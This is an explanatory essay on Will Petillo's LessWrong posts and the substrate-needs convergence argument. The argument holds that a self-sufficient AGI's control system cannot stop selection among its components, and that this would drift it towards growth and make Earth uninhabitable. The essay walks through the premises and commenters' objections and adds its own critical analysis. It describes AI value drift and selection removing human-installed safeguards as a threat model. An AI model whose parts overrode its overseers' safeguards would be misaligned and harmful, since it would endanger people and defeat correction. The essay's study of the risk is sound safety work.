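# Will Petillo's "Lenses of Control" and the argument that AGI cannot be kept safe in the long run

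## What is substrate-needs convergence, and how did Petillo come to write about it?

Substrate-needs convergence (SNC) is the theory that artificial intelligence able to sustain itself without people would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for biological life, whatever values its builders gave it. Such an AI would keep changing as it repaired and replaced its own parts. Something like natural selection would favour the parts that helped it grow, and this growth would push conditions on Earth outside the range that living things can survive. The philosopher Forrest Landry developed the argument, and Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI safety research, spread it. In 2024 Will Petillo, a former video game programmer who volunteers for the campaign group PauseAI, restated it in three posts on LessWrong, a community blog that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk.

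In his introduction to the series, *Substrate Needs Convergence*, Petillo says that if the theory is right, the only safe course with artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not to build it. He and Ellen argue from premises and analogies, and neither reports an experiment.

### Good values that do not last

Most writing on AI risk is about machines with the wrong goals. Researchers who focus on this problem doubt that off switches or guardrails could restrain a superintelligent system, so they try to build one whose goals match people's, an approach called alignment. They commonly worry that a system may follow its instructions literally without achieving their purpose, or learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it elsewhere.

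In his first post, *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Petillo supposes that an artificial superintelligence at first acts in line with the goals humans gave it. He then asks whether it might still be in an "attractor basin", a range of starting points from which a system drifts towards the same end, and whether that end might be unsafe for people. He lists what standard alignment theory needs: a reliable way to instil goals, a way to select goals that the makers would accept, makers who choose for humanity and not just themselves, and some assurance that reckless or hostile builders will not displace the safe systems with unsafe ones. SNC adds a fifth requirement, a system that starts safe must stay safe at scale and over the long term, and the theory's defenders put the chance of meeting this requirement at zero.

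Petillo assumes an aligned AI for the sake of argument, not out of optimism about alignment. As he explained in a comment under the first post, an unaligned superintelligence would probably kill everyone for reasons unrelated to SNC, so SNC adds a separate reason for concern only if the AI is aligned. "Aligned" here means little more than "would not kill everyone if SNC were false". This assumption makes the argument independent of how alignment research turns out. It also makes the argument harder to make, because it has to show that the predicted outcome would occur even with a very capable machine trying to prevent it.

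### The terms

A system's substrate is the physical material it is made of and must maintain, such as silicon hardware or living tissue. Its needs are the conditions under which that material can form and persist; the term doesn't imply that the machine wants anything. In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen uses temperature to illustrate how machine needs differ from human ones. Producing silicon chips requires temperatures above 1,400 °C, computation runs best in extreme cold, and a human body can survive neither. He warns that the example is misleading because a control system can measure and regulate temperature. He is concerned about innumerable subtler conditions that an AGI's own detection and correction would miss.

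The meaning of AGI matters most for following the dispute. People usually use the term for a machine that can match or exceed humans across most intellectual work. In a comment in *All of WillPetillo's Comments + Replies*, Petillo calls his own usage "somewhat nonstandard" and defines an AGI as an AI system comprehensive enough to be self-sufficient. Ellen reaches the same definition by reasoning that physical parts break down, so a system that maintains itself must also make its own spare parts, which means running the mines, chemical plants, chip factories and assembly lines behind them. By this standard, a program could outperform every living expert and still not count as AGI, so long as people kept its data centres supplied. A system that did count would be less like a single mind than a changing population of components, including both software and heavy industry.

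Artificial superintelligence (ASI) plays a smaller part. Petillo uses the term for an AI at the theoretical limit of cognitive ability, still subject to physics, mainly so that objectors can base their case on the most capable AI possible. His terminology shifts slightly across the series, from ASI throughout the first post to mostly AGI in the later ones.

A control system is the part of the machinery that detects departures from its goals and corrects them. Ellen, in *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, breaks this work into detecting effects, modelling them, simulating where they lead, comparing the result with a reference value, and acting to correct it. A thermostat does a crude version of this for one room. An AGI's control system would have to do it for the effects of a worldwide industrial apparatus, of which it would be only a part.

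The same page defines an AGI as "safe" if the conditions it changes on Earth stay within the range humans need to survive, which is a very low bar. It defines "long term" as forever in theory and more than a thousand years in practice. Ellen reports Landry's estimate that selection among the parts of self-sufficient machinery would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years. Ellen gives several reasons it would happen this fast, including that factories could reproduce hardware in days to months while humans take decades to reproduce, but he doesn't show a calculation for the figure.

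SNC takes half its name from instrumental convergence, the older thesis that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as survival and resources, because those means serve almost any goal. An AI might plan to build more computers, for instance, to predict the results of its actions better. Ellen calls SNC the "hidden complement" of this. Instrumental convergence comes from optimisation inside the machine towards goals it represents, whereas SNC comes from selection outside the machine and doesn't require any part of the AI to plan. Components become more common if their side effects happen to create more of the conditions for their own production, and the rest dwindle. An AI with good values could perhaps recognise a dangerous plan of its own and drop it, but selection involves no such plan, which is why Ellen and Landry think good values offer so little protection.

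### From Landry's dialogue to Ellen's three steps

Landry set out the argument in research notes and in a dialogue, *No People as Pets*. The dialogue's subtitle describes "exogenous" alignment as a complete failure. The term means roughly the attempt to keep an AGI friendly through outside pressures such as economic incentives. By January 2024 Roman Yen had published a summary for lay readers, *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, with help from Landry and Ellen.

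Yen centres the argument on a barrier between machine life and carbon-based life, which need such different surroundings that they must be kept apart. Only the machines could build and maintain it, because their side would have the harsher chemistry and greater energies. The barrier would also have to hold perfectly forever, since one breach could let a self-replicating machine through. Humans would therefore need to give the machines a reason to maintain it. Landry divides everything people trade into physical labour, intelligence and reproduction, and argues that a mature AGI would want none of these from us. The title refers to the conclusion that the machines would have no reason to keep people even as pets.

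Linda Linsefors, a co-organiser of AI Safety Camp, objected in the comments that this restates the ordinary alignment problem. Humans' lack of instrumental value to an AI determines what happens if nobody makes the AI care about them. An AI that did care would maintain the barrier without needing anything in return. In Yen's summary, the answer is that an AGI constantly rewrites its own code and will sooner or later overwrite or get around any instruction to protect the barrier. But that is a claim about control and doesn't depend on the economic argument. Landry also turned to control in his reply to Linsefors. He first argued that two agents can stay aligned only to the degree that they share a metabolism, which asserts the disputed connection more than it demonstrates it. He then said that no variation of control theory could fully constrain what such a system causes.

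Landry had already made that side of the case on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 181*), in an episode recorded in March 2023, on the day OpenAI released its GPT-4 paper. He said that safety would require knowing a system's inputs, modelling its internal workings, predicting its outputs, judging them against a standard and restraining the bad ones. He holds that each of these faces hard limits, some mathematical and some physical, and that misalignment is therefore guaranteed.

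Ellen led the argument with the limits of control. He wrote a long post, "The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?", refined it over five months, and then published an excerpt as *The convergent dynamic we missed*. The excerpt ends by summarizing the argument in three parts.

- **Fundamental limits.** An AGI's components affect their surroundings in more ways than any built-in method can detect and correct.
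- **Uncontrollable feedback.** Some of the uncorrected effects help to maintain or copy the very hardware that produced them. These loops run through the outside world, and the AGI's internal correction cannot close them all off.
- **Substrate-needs convergence.** Parts that benefit from such loops persist and multiply, so the environment shifts towards what the machines need, which conflicts with what organic bodies need.

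Suppose two versions of a factory's control software do their job equally well, but one leaves the air around the plant slightly drier. Its circuits corrode more slowly, its factories last longer, and after some decades there are more of them. Nobody chose dry air as a goal, and a control system that doesn't track humidity outside the plant would not detect the change, so it could not correct it. Ellen claims that an AGI would keep producing effects like this and could not catch enough of them. The claim depends on the word "enough", because people also live with countless effects they do not control, and most of those are harmless.

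### AI Safety Camp

Much of this work has been done through one small institution, AI Safety Camp. Linsefors, Ellen and Kralisch (2024) describe it in *Invitation to lead a project at AI Safety Camp (Virtual Edition, 2025)* as a three-month online programme in which people with ideas for AI safety research find a team to pursue them. Ellen helps to run the camp. On his LessWrong profile, under the name Remmelt, he gives his role as research coordinator of its "Stop/Pause" area, which is for projects that aim to halt or slow AI development.

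The camp has also hosted attempts to make the theory more rigorous, which were still under way well after Petillo's first post. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs*, from September 2025, lists a project to formalise a model of "AGI uncontainability". Ellen was project lead, Landry was supervisor, and Anders Sandberg, a researcher who had earlier discussed the argument with them at length, was research lead.

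### Petillo's route to the argument

Petillo came to AI safety from outside the research world. In a May 2025 interview, Into AI Safety's *Getting Into PauseAI w/ Will Petillo*, he says he was a teacher, a paralegal in an intellectual property office, a semiconductor engineer at Tokyo Electron and then a game programmer. He later used the temperatures and chemicals of silicon wafer production as an example of the clash between machines and living things. He had read Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known early writer on AI risk, ten or fifteen years before, and had found the subject interesting but not fully convincing. The release of ChatGPT made the risk seem much closer.

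He first joined PauseAI's online server partly to argue, because he feared that its protests would backfire. Meanwhile, he tried technical work, building a tool for testing algorithms against safety benchmarks in simple game worlds. He showed it at an online "unconference" on AI safety, and the people he met there gave him the idea for *Guardians of Alignment*, a series of video interviews with researchers. His published interviews include one with Vanessa Kosoy on the value of theoretical research and one with Robert Kralisch on simulators. He also interviewed Ellen and lists that conversation among the sources for his first post, along with Landry's dialogue, Yen's summary, Ellen's long post and a discussion with Sandberg.

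The interviews left Petillo more impressed by volunteers than by the large AI companies. They also convinced him that technical work depends on policy, because a good idea achieves little if the money goes to a worse one. By 2025 he was volunteering close to full time for PauseAI, welcoming new members.

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, published on 7 March 2024, sets out SNC as a chain of nine steps. The other two posts followed later that year. Readers of the first post replied that engineers already run complicated systems with very few failures, and Petillo suspected that these readers and the theory's defenders had different kinds of failure in mind. He wrote "Lenses of Control" to explain the difference. The third post, *The Robot, the Puppet-master, and the Psychohistorian*, compares three ways of picturing an AGI's power over the world. A clever robot could leave Earth. A puppet-master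 commands a loyal empire of machines. The psychohistorian, whom Petillo borrows from Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, has excellent models of society but can only nudge it. According to SNC, a self-sufficient AGI is necessarily in the psychohistorian's position, but the real world lacks the order that makes the nudges work in the novels.

Petillo's own projects at AI Safety Camp began after the first post, and neither is about SNC. At the tenth camp, announced in October 2024, he led a team on simulator theory, which treats language models as simulators of characters rather than as tools or agents (*AI Safety Camp 10*). *AI Safety Camp 11*, from November 2025, lists him as the lead of a project to model possible routes to an international treaty that would pause AI development.

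### His stance

Petillo opens the series by declining to say whether the argument is true. He writes in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* that the ideas deserve enough attention for people to accept or reject them on reasoned grounds. He had at first misunderstood the core claim, and he became less sceptical as he understood it better. He tries to show only that the argument is plausible, which he distinguishes from showing that it is likely or proven. He notes that at least some of the researchers behind SNC say it is provably true.

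Ellen helped edit the post so that Petillo could check that he was representing the theory accurately, "at least to a rough, first approximation". The post is therefore a good guide to what the theory's defenders believe, but a poor independent test of whether they are right.

Petillo argues for the theory with some energy in later exchanges, but his support for PauseAI does not depend on it. In the 2025 interview, he said he chose PauseAI because he expects existential risk from AI fairly soon and thinks AI worsens most other global problems. In one comment, he places the dispute near the top of a scale of how hard alignment might be. He writes that the question is whether the true difficulty is 9 or 10, and that he would want to "shut it all down" at either.

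## How does the argument get from imperfect control to the end of biological life?

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* has eight premises and a conclusion. Petillo gives each premise as much space as he thinks its counter-intuitiveness deserves, so the claim that machines have an advantage over living things gets a single line. He treats the AI as a population of components, but assumes nothing about whether one AI or many will dominate, how quickly they will arrive or how hierarchical they will be. Paraphrased, his steps are:

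| Step | Claim | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any system can sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on only part of its environment. | Logical, from physical limits |
| 2 | Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself has effects that even a superintelligence cannot foresee. | Logical |
| 3 | Some of these effects make parts of the AI more growth-oriented than it intended. | Analogy with disease |
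| 4 | Selection favours growth-oriented parts over parts that serve the original goals. | Logical, if copies inherit the difference |
| 5 | Holding off this selection takes more control than any system can have. | Analogy; Petillo leaves the proof to others |
| 6 | Parts that best meet their own needs gradually replace the rest. | Logical, from steps 3 to 5 |
| 7 | Silicon machines and carbon-based life need incompatible conditions. | Empirical, from industry |
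| 8 | Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over living things. | Empirical, by extrapolation |
| 9 | The AI therefore expands until it destroys all biological life, whatever its first values. | Logical, if the rest holds |

### Errors and variation

The limits in step 1 are the least disputed part of the argument. Sensors and actuators have limited reach and add noise, and a model of the world has to be simpler than the world. Even a commenter who rejected the argument agreed that some small error is nearly inevitable. Petillo compares complete prediction with perpetual motion and faster-than-light travel, which no amount of intelligence would make possible. The comparison supports the claim that there will be errors but doesn't show how large they will be, since a forecast, unlike a perpetual motion machine, can fail by a trivial amount. Petillo adds that errors grow as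 an AI acts on the whole world and gains more interacting parts, which is plausible, though he doesn't say how fast they grow.

The self-modification in step 2 makes surprises harder to avoid. A self-sufficient machine has to replace worn parts, and no replacement is an exact physical copy. It also has to learn. Ellen argues that a system learns in order to take in patterns it did not understand before, so it cannot predict how it will behave once it has them. This supports step 2 better than sensor noise does, because better instruments would not remove the problem.

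Step 3 requires some of the surprises to favour growth. Petillo's idea of evolution covers more than random mutations, such as cosmic rays flipping bits in a computer's memory, which engineers already know how to correct. It also includes code that the AI learns from its inputs, differences in how its hardware is assembled, and new connections between existing components. New connections matter because they can give an old part a new function. Ellen's example is the hair-like filaments on the front legs of small dinosaurs, which became feathers for gliding and later for flight, without any plan to produce flight.

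Petillo uses cancer to show how a growth-oriented part might survive. The immune system suppresses most cells that turn cancerous, but some resist and kill the patient. He leaves open whether an AI would do better than the immune system because of its intelligence, or worse because of its scale and complexity. The analogy is also imperfect because a tumour almost always dies with its host, so cancers don't get better at evading immune systems from one patient to the next. But as one LessWrong commenter pointed out, humanity survives cancer partly because the disease kills people one at a time, and a single worldwide AI would have no other hosts to outlive it.

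Petillo also compares the process to toxoplasma, which he calls a virus but which is a single-celled parasite. In the standard account, it reaches a rat's brain and removes the rat's fear of the smell of cats. A cat then eats the rat, and the parasite reproduces in the cat. Petillo uses this to illustrate value drift, in which a small change redirects the goals of a much more capable host. Ellen points out that the comparison is flawed because toxoplasma gets the rat killed, whereas a change that promoted growth could benefit the machinery carrying it. He thinks this makes matters worse, because selection would then tend to remove the safeguards that people had installed for their own protection. Those safeguards would burden the machinery, like a faulty immune system that kills healthy gut bacteria.

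Both diseases show that something small and simple can defeat defences that usually work. Neither shows how often this would happen to machines, whose defences engineers could design and revise. Ellen also makes a stronger claim than Petillo needs. In his June 2023 post, *The Control Problem*, Ellen wrote that *all* AGI outputs will tend to select for the conditions its hardware needs. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy, who expected one AI to gain a decisive advantage and steer the world, thought that sentence was probably the core of their disagreement. Petillo's step 3 requires only that some parts drift towards growth, which is much easier to believe.

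### Selection against removal

Petillo calls step 4 uncontroversial. It is nearly a tautology that variants which leave more copies become more common. He adds that selection is a matter of degree, so a part wholly devoted to growth has an edge over one partly devoted to it, which has an edge over one with no tendency toward growth. He expects growth-oriented goals to be added to the original ones at first and to displace them later.

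But which variants leave more copies depends on their surroundings, which include the AI's control system. On a farm, the animals the breeder prefers have the most offspring, even if they would do badly in the wild. Similarly, a control system that reliably removed fast-growing parts would make fast growth a disadvantage. Step 4 therefore leads to trouble only where removal is too weak to cancel the advantage of fast growth, which is the subject of step 5.

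Some sceptics doubt that selection matters much against intelligence. Dakara, who argued with Petillo at length, noted that people now have fewer children than their grandparents did, even though evolution favours reproduction. This shows that culture can outrun selection for a few generations, but not that selection has stopped, because families that still have many children contribute more to the next generation. In *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?*, Ellen answers friends in technical AI safety who think of evolution as a poor optimisation algorithm that took about four billion years to produce humans. He agrees that evolution is dumb and slow, but replies that they are thinking of a program running inside a computer, while selection is a physical process that also acts on the computer itself. That explains why an AI could not just switch to a better algorithm, but not why its control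 system would lose to selection.

Step 5 is supposed to explain that. Petillo describes the shortfall in control as a difference in kind that more resources would not eliminate. He says a proof is beyond the scope of the post and instead offers an intuition about simulation. An AI may build excellent models, but how far it can rely on them also depends on whether errors in the real world cancel out or grow.

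Petillo's example of cancelling errors is the ideal gas law. Nobody can track every molecule in a litre of air, but there are more than 10²² of them, and their individual movements average out. Relative to the total, random fluctuations shrink roughly as one over the square root of the number of molecules, so here they are less than one part in a hundred billion. Asimov's psychohistorians assume that societies behave the same way.

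The three-body problem, which is to calculate the paths of three objects orbiting one another, is the opposite case. It is easy to simulate, but in a chaotic arrangement a small initial error δ grows roughly as δe^(λt), where t is time and λ measures how unstable the system is. Each tenfold improvement in measuring the starting positions therefore extends a useful forecast by the same fixed period, ln(10)/λ. If the world is mostly like this, even enormous gains in intelligence would extend an AI's foresight only modestly.

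The contrast is useful but doesn't settle much. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead even though the Sun, Earth and Moon are three bodies. Control also doesn't require long-range prediction, only corrections that come faster than errors grow. Operators keep space telescopes near unstable points in space, for example, by correcting the drift with small thruster burns every few weeks, before it grows large.

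A small model makes the comparison of speeds explicit. It is not Petillo's or Ellen's, and its numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a variant of some component grows 5% faster per cycle of replacement than the other components, and the control system finds and removes a fraction *c* of the variant in each cycle. The ratio of the variant to the rest then changes each cycle by a factor of

1.05 × (1 − *c*).

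With no removal, the ratio doubles in about 14 cycles. If *c* is 4%, the factor is 1.05 × 0.96 = 1.008, and the ratio doubles in about 87 cycles. If *c* is 5%, the factor is 0.9975, and the variant slowly dwindles. The threshold between growth and decline is 1 − 1/1.05, or about 4.8%. Just below it, the variant grows so slowly that nothing looks wrong for a long time. With *c* at 4% and a cycle of one month, a variant that started at one part in a million would take about 145 years to equal the rest.

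In these terms, premise 5 is that no system can stay above the threshold for every variant, everywhere, for as long as the machinery exists. Removal needn't be perfect. If *c* is 5% and new copies of the variant keep arising at a rate of one per million components per cycle, its share settles at about 0.04%. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the variant does. If *c* can rise with effort, the problem is one of degree. To show a "difference in kind", Petillo needs a reason why *c* must stay near zero for some dangerous variants, however much effort the AI spends. Ellen's reason is that selection acts through every physical effect a component has, while control acts only through effects that the system tracks.

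If premise 5 is true, most of step 6 follows, because parts that serve their own persistence will become increasingly common relative to the rest. Petillo goes further and describes parts that are "maximally efficient" at meeting their own needs. Selection rarely achieves this in nature, where organisms keep many inefficient leftover traits. But the conclusion doesn't require maximal efficiency, only a large enough shift towards growth.

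### From growth to extinction

Step 7 connects growth with harm, and Petillo supports it in a few sentences. Factories make silicon wafers with heat and chemicals that would kill a person, and industrial expansion has already damaged the natural environment. He says the conflict between machine and organism would continue inside a hybrid of the two.

These observations are accurate, but they don't establish a "fundamental" incompatibility. Furnaces for making silicon crystals run inside buildings where people work, because engineers contain the lethal conditions. For step 7 to support the conclusion, the machines must also do better when conditions outside the factory change, or their waste must build up faster than anything removes it. Ellen's best candidates for the first are oxygen and water, which living things need and which corrode hardware. Drier air with less oxygen would suit exposed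 machinery, but he and Petillo leave open the empirical question of how much advantage this would have over sealing the machinery in a casing.

Petillo asked in the comments whether SNC would still apply if companies bred living creatures to do the work of advanced AI. A defender of the theory replied that it would not, or only to a limited extent, unless the creatures moved their minds onto machines. So the danger in SNC depends on a population having physical requirements that differ from ours, as well as on intelligence and evolution.

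The competitive advantage in step 8 is based on present technology. Ellen notes that electric motors outperform muscles, that chips work without oxygen, and that machines can copy code far faster than people can teach one another. He concedes that brains use much less energy than current chips and that machine life needs a large initial investment, which he thinks humans are now making. Living things also have advantages that he doesn't consider. Some bacteria can double in about twenty minutes using materials from their surroundings, while a chip factory depends on suppliers around the world. Machines may well beat people at most economic tasks, but this doesn't mean they would beat all of biology at growing and spreading.

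This matters for step 9 because Petillo concludes that all biological life would be lost. Microbes live kilometres underground and in water hotter than 100 °C, so machinery could make the planet uninhabitable for people long before it killed everything. The weaker conclusion, that people could no longer live on the planet, is easier to defend and would be bad enough.

Petillo considers the possibility that the AI would stop before consuming the last pockets of life because the gains from doing so would shrink. He calls this "grasping at straws" and says that sceptics must explain why any region would stay off limits to every component indefinitely. He has a point that a forest can be destroyed without being targeted, since changes in the air or water can reach it from elsewhere. Placing the burden of proof on sceptics is reasonable when arguing that extinction is plausible, but anyone who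 says it is certain has to show that the pressure continues until no life is left. Human industry has not gone that far, and Petillo attributes this to our dependence on the biosphere, which a self-sufficient AI would not share.

### Does selection get started?

Selection requires differences between components, and its effects build up only if copies inherit those differences. A LessWrong commenter called chasmani questioned whether an AI would have such differences. Information theory shows that suitable coding can make copying errors as rare as anyone likes over a finite period, which would leave selection little variation to act on. A single AI would also have no rivals, and it might stay at a local optimum, a design that any small change would make worse.

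In a series of questions, Ellen replied that the mathematician Claude Shannon proved his result about error correction for a single communication channel, while an AGI would exchange signals with its surroundings along countless routes. Correcting bits also doesn't catch higher-level problems, since a malicious program can arrive with every bit intact. Selection doesn't require rival agents either, because virus particles, cancer cells and stretches of junk DNA all undergo it within a single body. Ellen also asked whether a local optimum offers much safety when an existing part can take on a new function without passing through small changes. Another commenter added that a slight change in an intelligent system's motivation could produce a large change in behaviour.

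These replies succeed on variation and rivalry. Perfect copying would not prevent the system from deliberately changing itself through learning, and components can compete within one AI.

Inheritance is a harder problem for SNC. Manufacturers make new chips from a master design, not by copying chips already in service. If an AGI did the same, an accidental quirk in one machine would disappear when that machine wore out. Suppose the quirk made machines last 20% longer. At any time there would be about 20% more of them than with the normal lifespan. Because each replacement would come from the original design, the increase would stop there, unlike a 5% advantage that compounds with every cycle.

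Software passes on its changes much more easily, because it spreads by copying. Control software that happened to keep the air around a factory dry could spread if the AGI copied the programs from its longest-lasting factories. The AGI would also have to revise its master designs as it learned, and accidental advantages could enter then. So selection would probably start, most easily in learned code. Its speed would depend on how strictly the AGI checked changes before copying them. After the exchange, chasmani thought the outcome depended on whether an AI could predict or control its own future innovations indefinitely.

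### Could the machines leave, share or hold back?

In a long exchange with Ellen under *The Control Problem*, a commenter named Mitchell argued that life on Earth might survive even a growing machine population. He accepted that the physical needs of machines create a real pressure, but he didn't accept that it must outweigh every opposing pressure.

Mitchell first noted that machines have the rest of the solar system to work with. Ellen replied that expecting them to leave was like expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide to move to another island, because a population of components makes no joint decision. Leaving takes resources, so selection favours the components that stay, and if some stayed for even a few more decades, that would be enough to end civilisation. This is a good answer to the idea that machines would drift away by themselves, but it doesn't deal with an AI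 whose designers had given it the means to coordinate its parts and enforce a departure. Ellen says that no such mechanism is available to the population, which assumes the failure of control that premise 5 is meant to establish.

Mitchell then asked why people can toilet-train an infant but could not convince a machine civilisation to stay off the Earth. Ellen gave seven differences, including that infants depend on adults, descend from children who listened to adults, eventually stop growing, and do only local damage. Mitchell answered that alignment research aims to give machines by design what evolution gave children. Ellen agreed that this was the aim but returned to whether designers could constrain machinery that keeps changing. Her list shows that machines would not acquire restraint by default, but it doesn't rule out building it in.

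Symbiosis was another possibility, since unrelated organisms have often come to depend on one another. Ellen objected that partnerships between organic creatures are no guide to relations between organisms and machines, particularly once the machines need nothing from us. This is a fair reason not to count on symbiosis with machines, but it doesn't rule it out. Ellen's stronger claim, that the two economies will separate completely, relies on Landry's economic argument, so it is open to Linsefors's objection that an AI that cared about people would need nothing in return. Selection would have to remove that care before the economies could separate completely.

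Mitchell's last example was the cow in India. The Hindu majority could use cattle for meat but has never accepted doing so, which he offered as a case of successful collective self-restraint by a more intelligent species. Ellen made several replies:

- Hinduism is about 4,000 years old, which is short on an evolutionary timescale.
- Cows and people are both mammals and need almost the same environment, so conditions that suit one generally suit the other.
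- People who eat meat do not keep growing beyond adult size, while machinery that consumed the biosphere could keep expanding.
- Some people in India do slaughter or export cattle, and among machines the restraint would have to be virtually universal.

The shared environment is the best of these replies, because it protects cows and would not protect us. Another commenter weakened Mitchell's example by mentioning an economic explanation for the custom. A family without enough grazing land can still keep a cow if it may wander onto other people's land. If the custom benefits the people who follow it, it is poor evidence that restraint can survive when it goes against self-interest.

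Ellen's demand for near-universal restraint is less convincing. A few violators would be enough to cause disaster if nothing stopped them from multiplying, but a society can tolerate some violations if others detect and remove the violators, just as the variant in the model stays rare when removal exceeds 4.8%. Ellen also says selection would give machines no basis for collective restraint, but Mitchell was asking about restraint that designers build in and the AIs themselves protect. Ellen responded by repeating that control cannot cover enough of the machinery's effects. He later reported that a reader of the exchange found this claim "more asserted than proven".

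## What do the two lenses of control add?

Petillo's readers had raised much the same complaint about premise 5, that preserving an AI's goals takes more control than any system can have. In *Lenses of Control*, he suggests that they share a picture of ASI as a "persistent super-optimizer", a machine so effective that its starting values roughly determine the future. In this picture, if those values are good, the world it makes will be good and stay good.

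This picture allows for instrumental convergence, so Petillo admits that it is not new to claim an AI would come to value expanding its own hardware. The new claim in SNC is that this implicit value eventually overrides the AI's explicit values wherever they conflict.

Premise 5 compares the control an AI needs with the most it could have, and Petillo thinks critics mainly dispute how much it needs. They expect an ASI to make even fewer errors than human engineers do. He grants that they may be right about the errors they have in mind, but says SNC is about another kind. He says that seeing the difference takes only another way of looking at familiar facts, not new data or even new logical arguments. The post can therefore change a reader's mind about what needs controlling, but it can't show that control would fail.

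The diagnosis also fits some critics better than others. Dakara, for example, argued that an ASI would work hard to protect good values, and didn't assume they would last by themselves.

### Two kinds of control

In wide-to-narrow control, a designer understands a whole domain, chooses a goal within it and builds a system to reach that goal. An error is a difference between what the system does and what the designer wanted. In narrow-to-wide control, the designer sees only a small part of the world, focuses on what is relevant to the problem, and builds something with far-reaching effects that nobody tried to think through. Some of these effects change what the designer wants from the next version.

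Petillo's first example is the jet plane. Engineers have mostly succeeded at wide-to-narrow control, since jets rarely crash. They have put much less effort into limiting jets' negative effects on society or directing the technology towards socially useful ends. Petillo also thinks it reasonable to assume that some side effects of jets in turn influenced later engineering, for example by pushing it towards military uses.

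His other example is the plough, which produced more food, as intended. He says it also helped bring about dense populations, elites who controlled the surplus, large-scale warfare and a new relationship with nature. These changes, he says, created demand for more technology, in a loop that is still accelerating. The history is a little off, because farming began thousands of years before the plough. But ploughing did make farming more intensive, and no early farmer could have planned the societies that followed.

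Petillo used a smaller example in a comment exchange with Dakara, who had pointed out that on a strict enough definition nobody controls even the position of a chair in their own room. Petillo conceded that a household robot could place a chair reliably, but he worried about what happens when the robot rewires its own thinking to learn the task, or invents a better chair and releases it into the economy.

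The examples of the jet and the plough show that people often neglect narrow-to-wide control, but they don't show that it is impossible. Petillo partly blames company law, which lets firms pass costs on to society and often rewards them for it, but an AI that cared about people would have no such incentive.

People have sometimes managed this kind of control. Around 1930, chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as safe refrigerants, and they worked well. In 1974, two researchers warned that the gases could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit them in 1987, and the layer is now slowly recovering. Nobody had foreseen the problem, but the damage built up slowly enough for people to notice and act. Still, it took them more than forty years to notice. Petillo is most concerned about effects that change the controller itself, whereas refrigerators couldn't alter what the regulators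 wanted.

### The ceiling on foresight

An ASI could be far better than people at thinking through such effects, but Petillo argues that there is a limit to how well it can do this. To predict what a new technology will do to the world, an AI has to model the whole world, including itself. A complete model would have to contain itself in full detail along with everything else, and no finite machine has room for that. So the AI must simplify, which makes its predictions less accurate, and in a chaotic world small inaccuracies can grow.

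*The Power of Intelligence* uses chaos theory to argue more generally that some tasks have a "low ceiling", meaning that even a superintelligence could not do them very well. Pinball, an example in *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, shows how this could happen. Uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so predicting ten more bounces requires measuring its starting position almost ten million times as precisely.

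*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* nevertheless warns against drawing large conclusions from such cases. If chaos made effective planning impossible, humans couldn't plan effectively either. We plan by finding regularities, and nobody has shown that we have found most of them. Control can also replace prediction. For example, a double pendulum swings chaotically, but a fast enough vibration can hold it upright.

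That post is about whether chaos would stop a superintelligence from taking over, and Petillo doesn't claim it would. An AI might easily outwit us and still be unable to keep the planet fit for us. The pendulum is more of a problem for him, because it suggests that an AI could keep conditions safe without modelling everything, if it knew what to hold steady. For human survival, the list of things to hold steady would start with air, water, food and temperature. Petillo answers that the boundary between details that matter and details that don't can be very complex, and Ellen worries about subtle conditions that would be missing from the list.

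### Selection as a rival

Petillo recognises that an aligned AI would react to its own mistakes. If it noticed harmful side effects, it could act more cautiously, counteract the damage and improve its model. It would never get everything right, but its errors might be self-limiting. A good world would then be an attractor state, much as a ball dropped into a bowl ends up at the bottom however erratic its path.

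He replies that evolution creates its own attractor, which is "fundamentally more powerful" than the one created by engineered values. Evolution acts constantly, on every part of the system and at every level, so he argues that it will find any flaw in the control system.

Petillo lists four sources of uncertainty that give it variants to act on. An AGI learns, and nobody can know in advance what it will learn. It learns in an open-ended range of new environments, so its designers can't list the situations it will have to handle. It has many components, each learning different things in different places. These components affect one another and their surroundings, which changes what they encounter next, and this feedback magnifies the other three uncertainties. Petillo worries most about variants that could override the control system or change its goals despite its efforts to protect them.

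A force that acts everywhere isn't necessarily strong, however. Gravity pulls on every part of a bridge all the time, yet some bridges have stood for two thousand years. Selection is more dangerous than gravity in one respect, because the things it acts on can adapt to whatever holds them back. But it favors only flaws that help some component persist or multiply. The four sources give good reason to expect a steady supply of surprises, but they don't show that the surprises would spread faster than an AI could correct them, so the claim "fundamentally more powerful" hasn't been established.

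### The robot, the puppet-master and the psychohistorian

In his third post, Petillo asks how much of the world an AGI's control system would command directly. People who picture AGI as a clever robot imagine one mind in one body, with full control of itself. Such a robot might well decide that Earth isn't worth fighting over when there is so much room in space, which Petillo says is a surprisingly common reason for optimism.

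A puppet-master AI runs factories and swarms of machines like a player in a strategy game. It would have no reason to abandon Earth, because any region that yielded more resources than it took to acquire would be worth developing. It expects serious threats to come only from outside, since it designed its machines to be loyal and can scrap the occasional defective one. This is close to the super-optimizer picture, in which the outcome depends almost entirely on the AI's values.

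The psychohistorian has excellent models but little direct power. The AI's control system is only one part of its machinery, which is only one part of the world, and both the machinery and the world keep changing in ways the AI didn't choose. Small interventions are too weak to keep events on course, and stronger ones have larger side effects. In Asimov's novels, the plan faces one serious threat, a conqueror called the Mule, whereas Petillo expects an AGI to face countless threats at every scale. Good values offer much less protection under this lens, because a well-meaning psychohistorian could still lose control of its machinery.

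One commenter accepted these categories but thought an ASI would be much closer to the puppet-master, because chaos has bounds. Nobody can forecast New York's weather a month ahead, but five hundred simultaneous tornadoes are almost impossible, and engineers can design buildings to withstand nearly any weather the city will get. Petillo called this a valid crux and asked whether the chaos would stay within bounds if an AI released a new technology that changed the world, and those changes then altered the AI's own learning and values.

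The comparison has a weakness, because components under selection could adapt to the controls on them, as bacteria adapt to antibiotics, whereas weather doesn't adapt to buildings. But an AI could choose not to use a technology whose effects it couldn't bound, as long as it didn't need that technology to survive.

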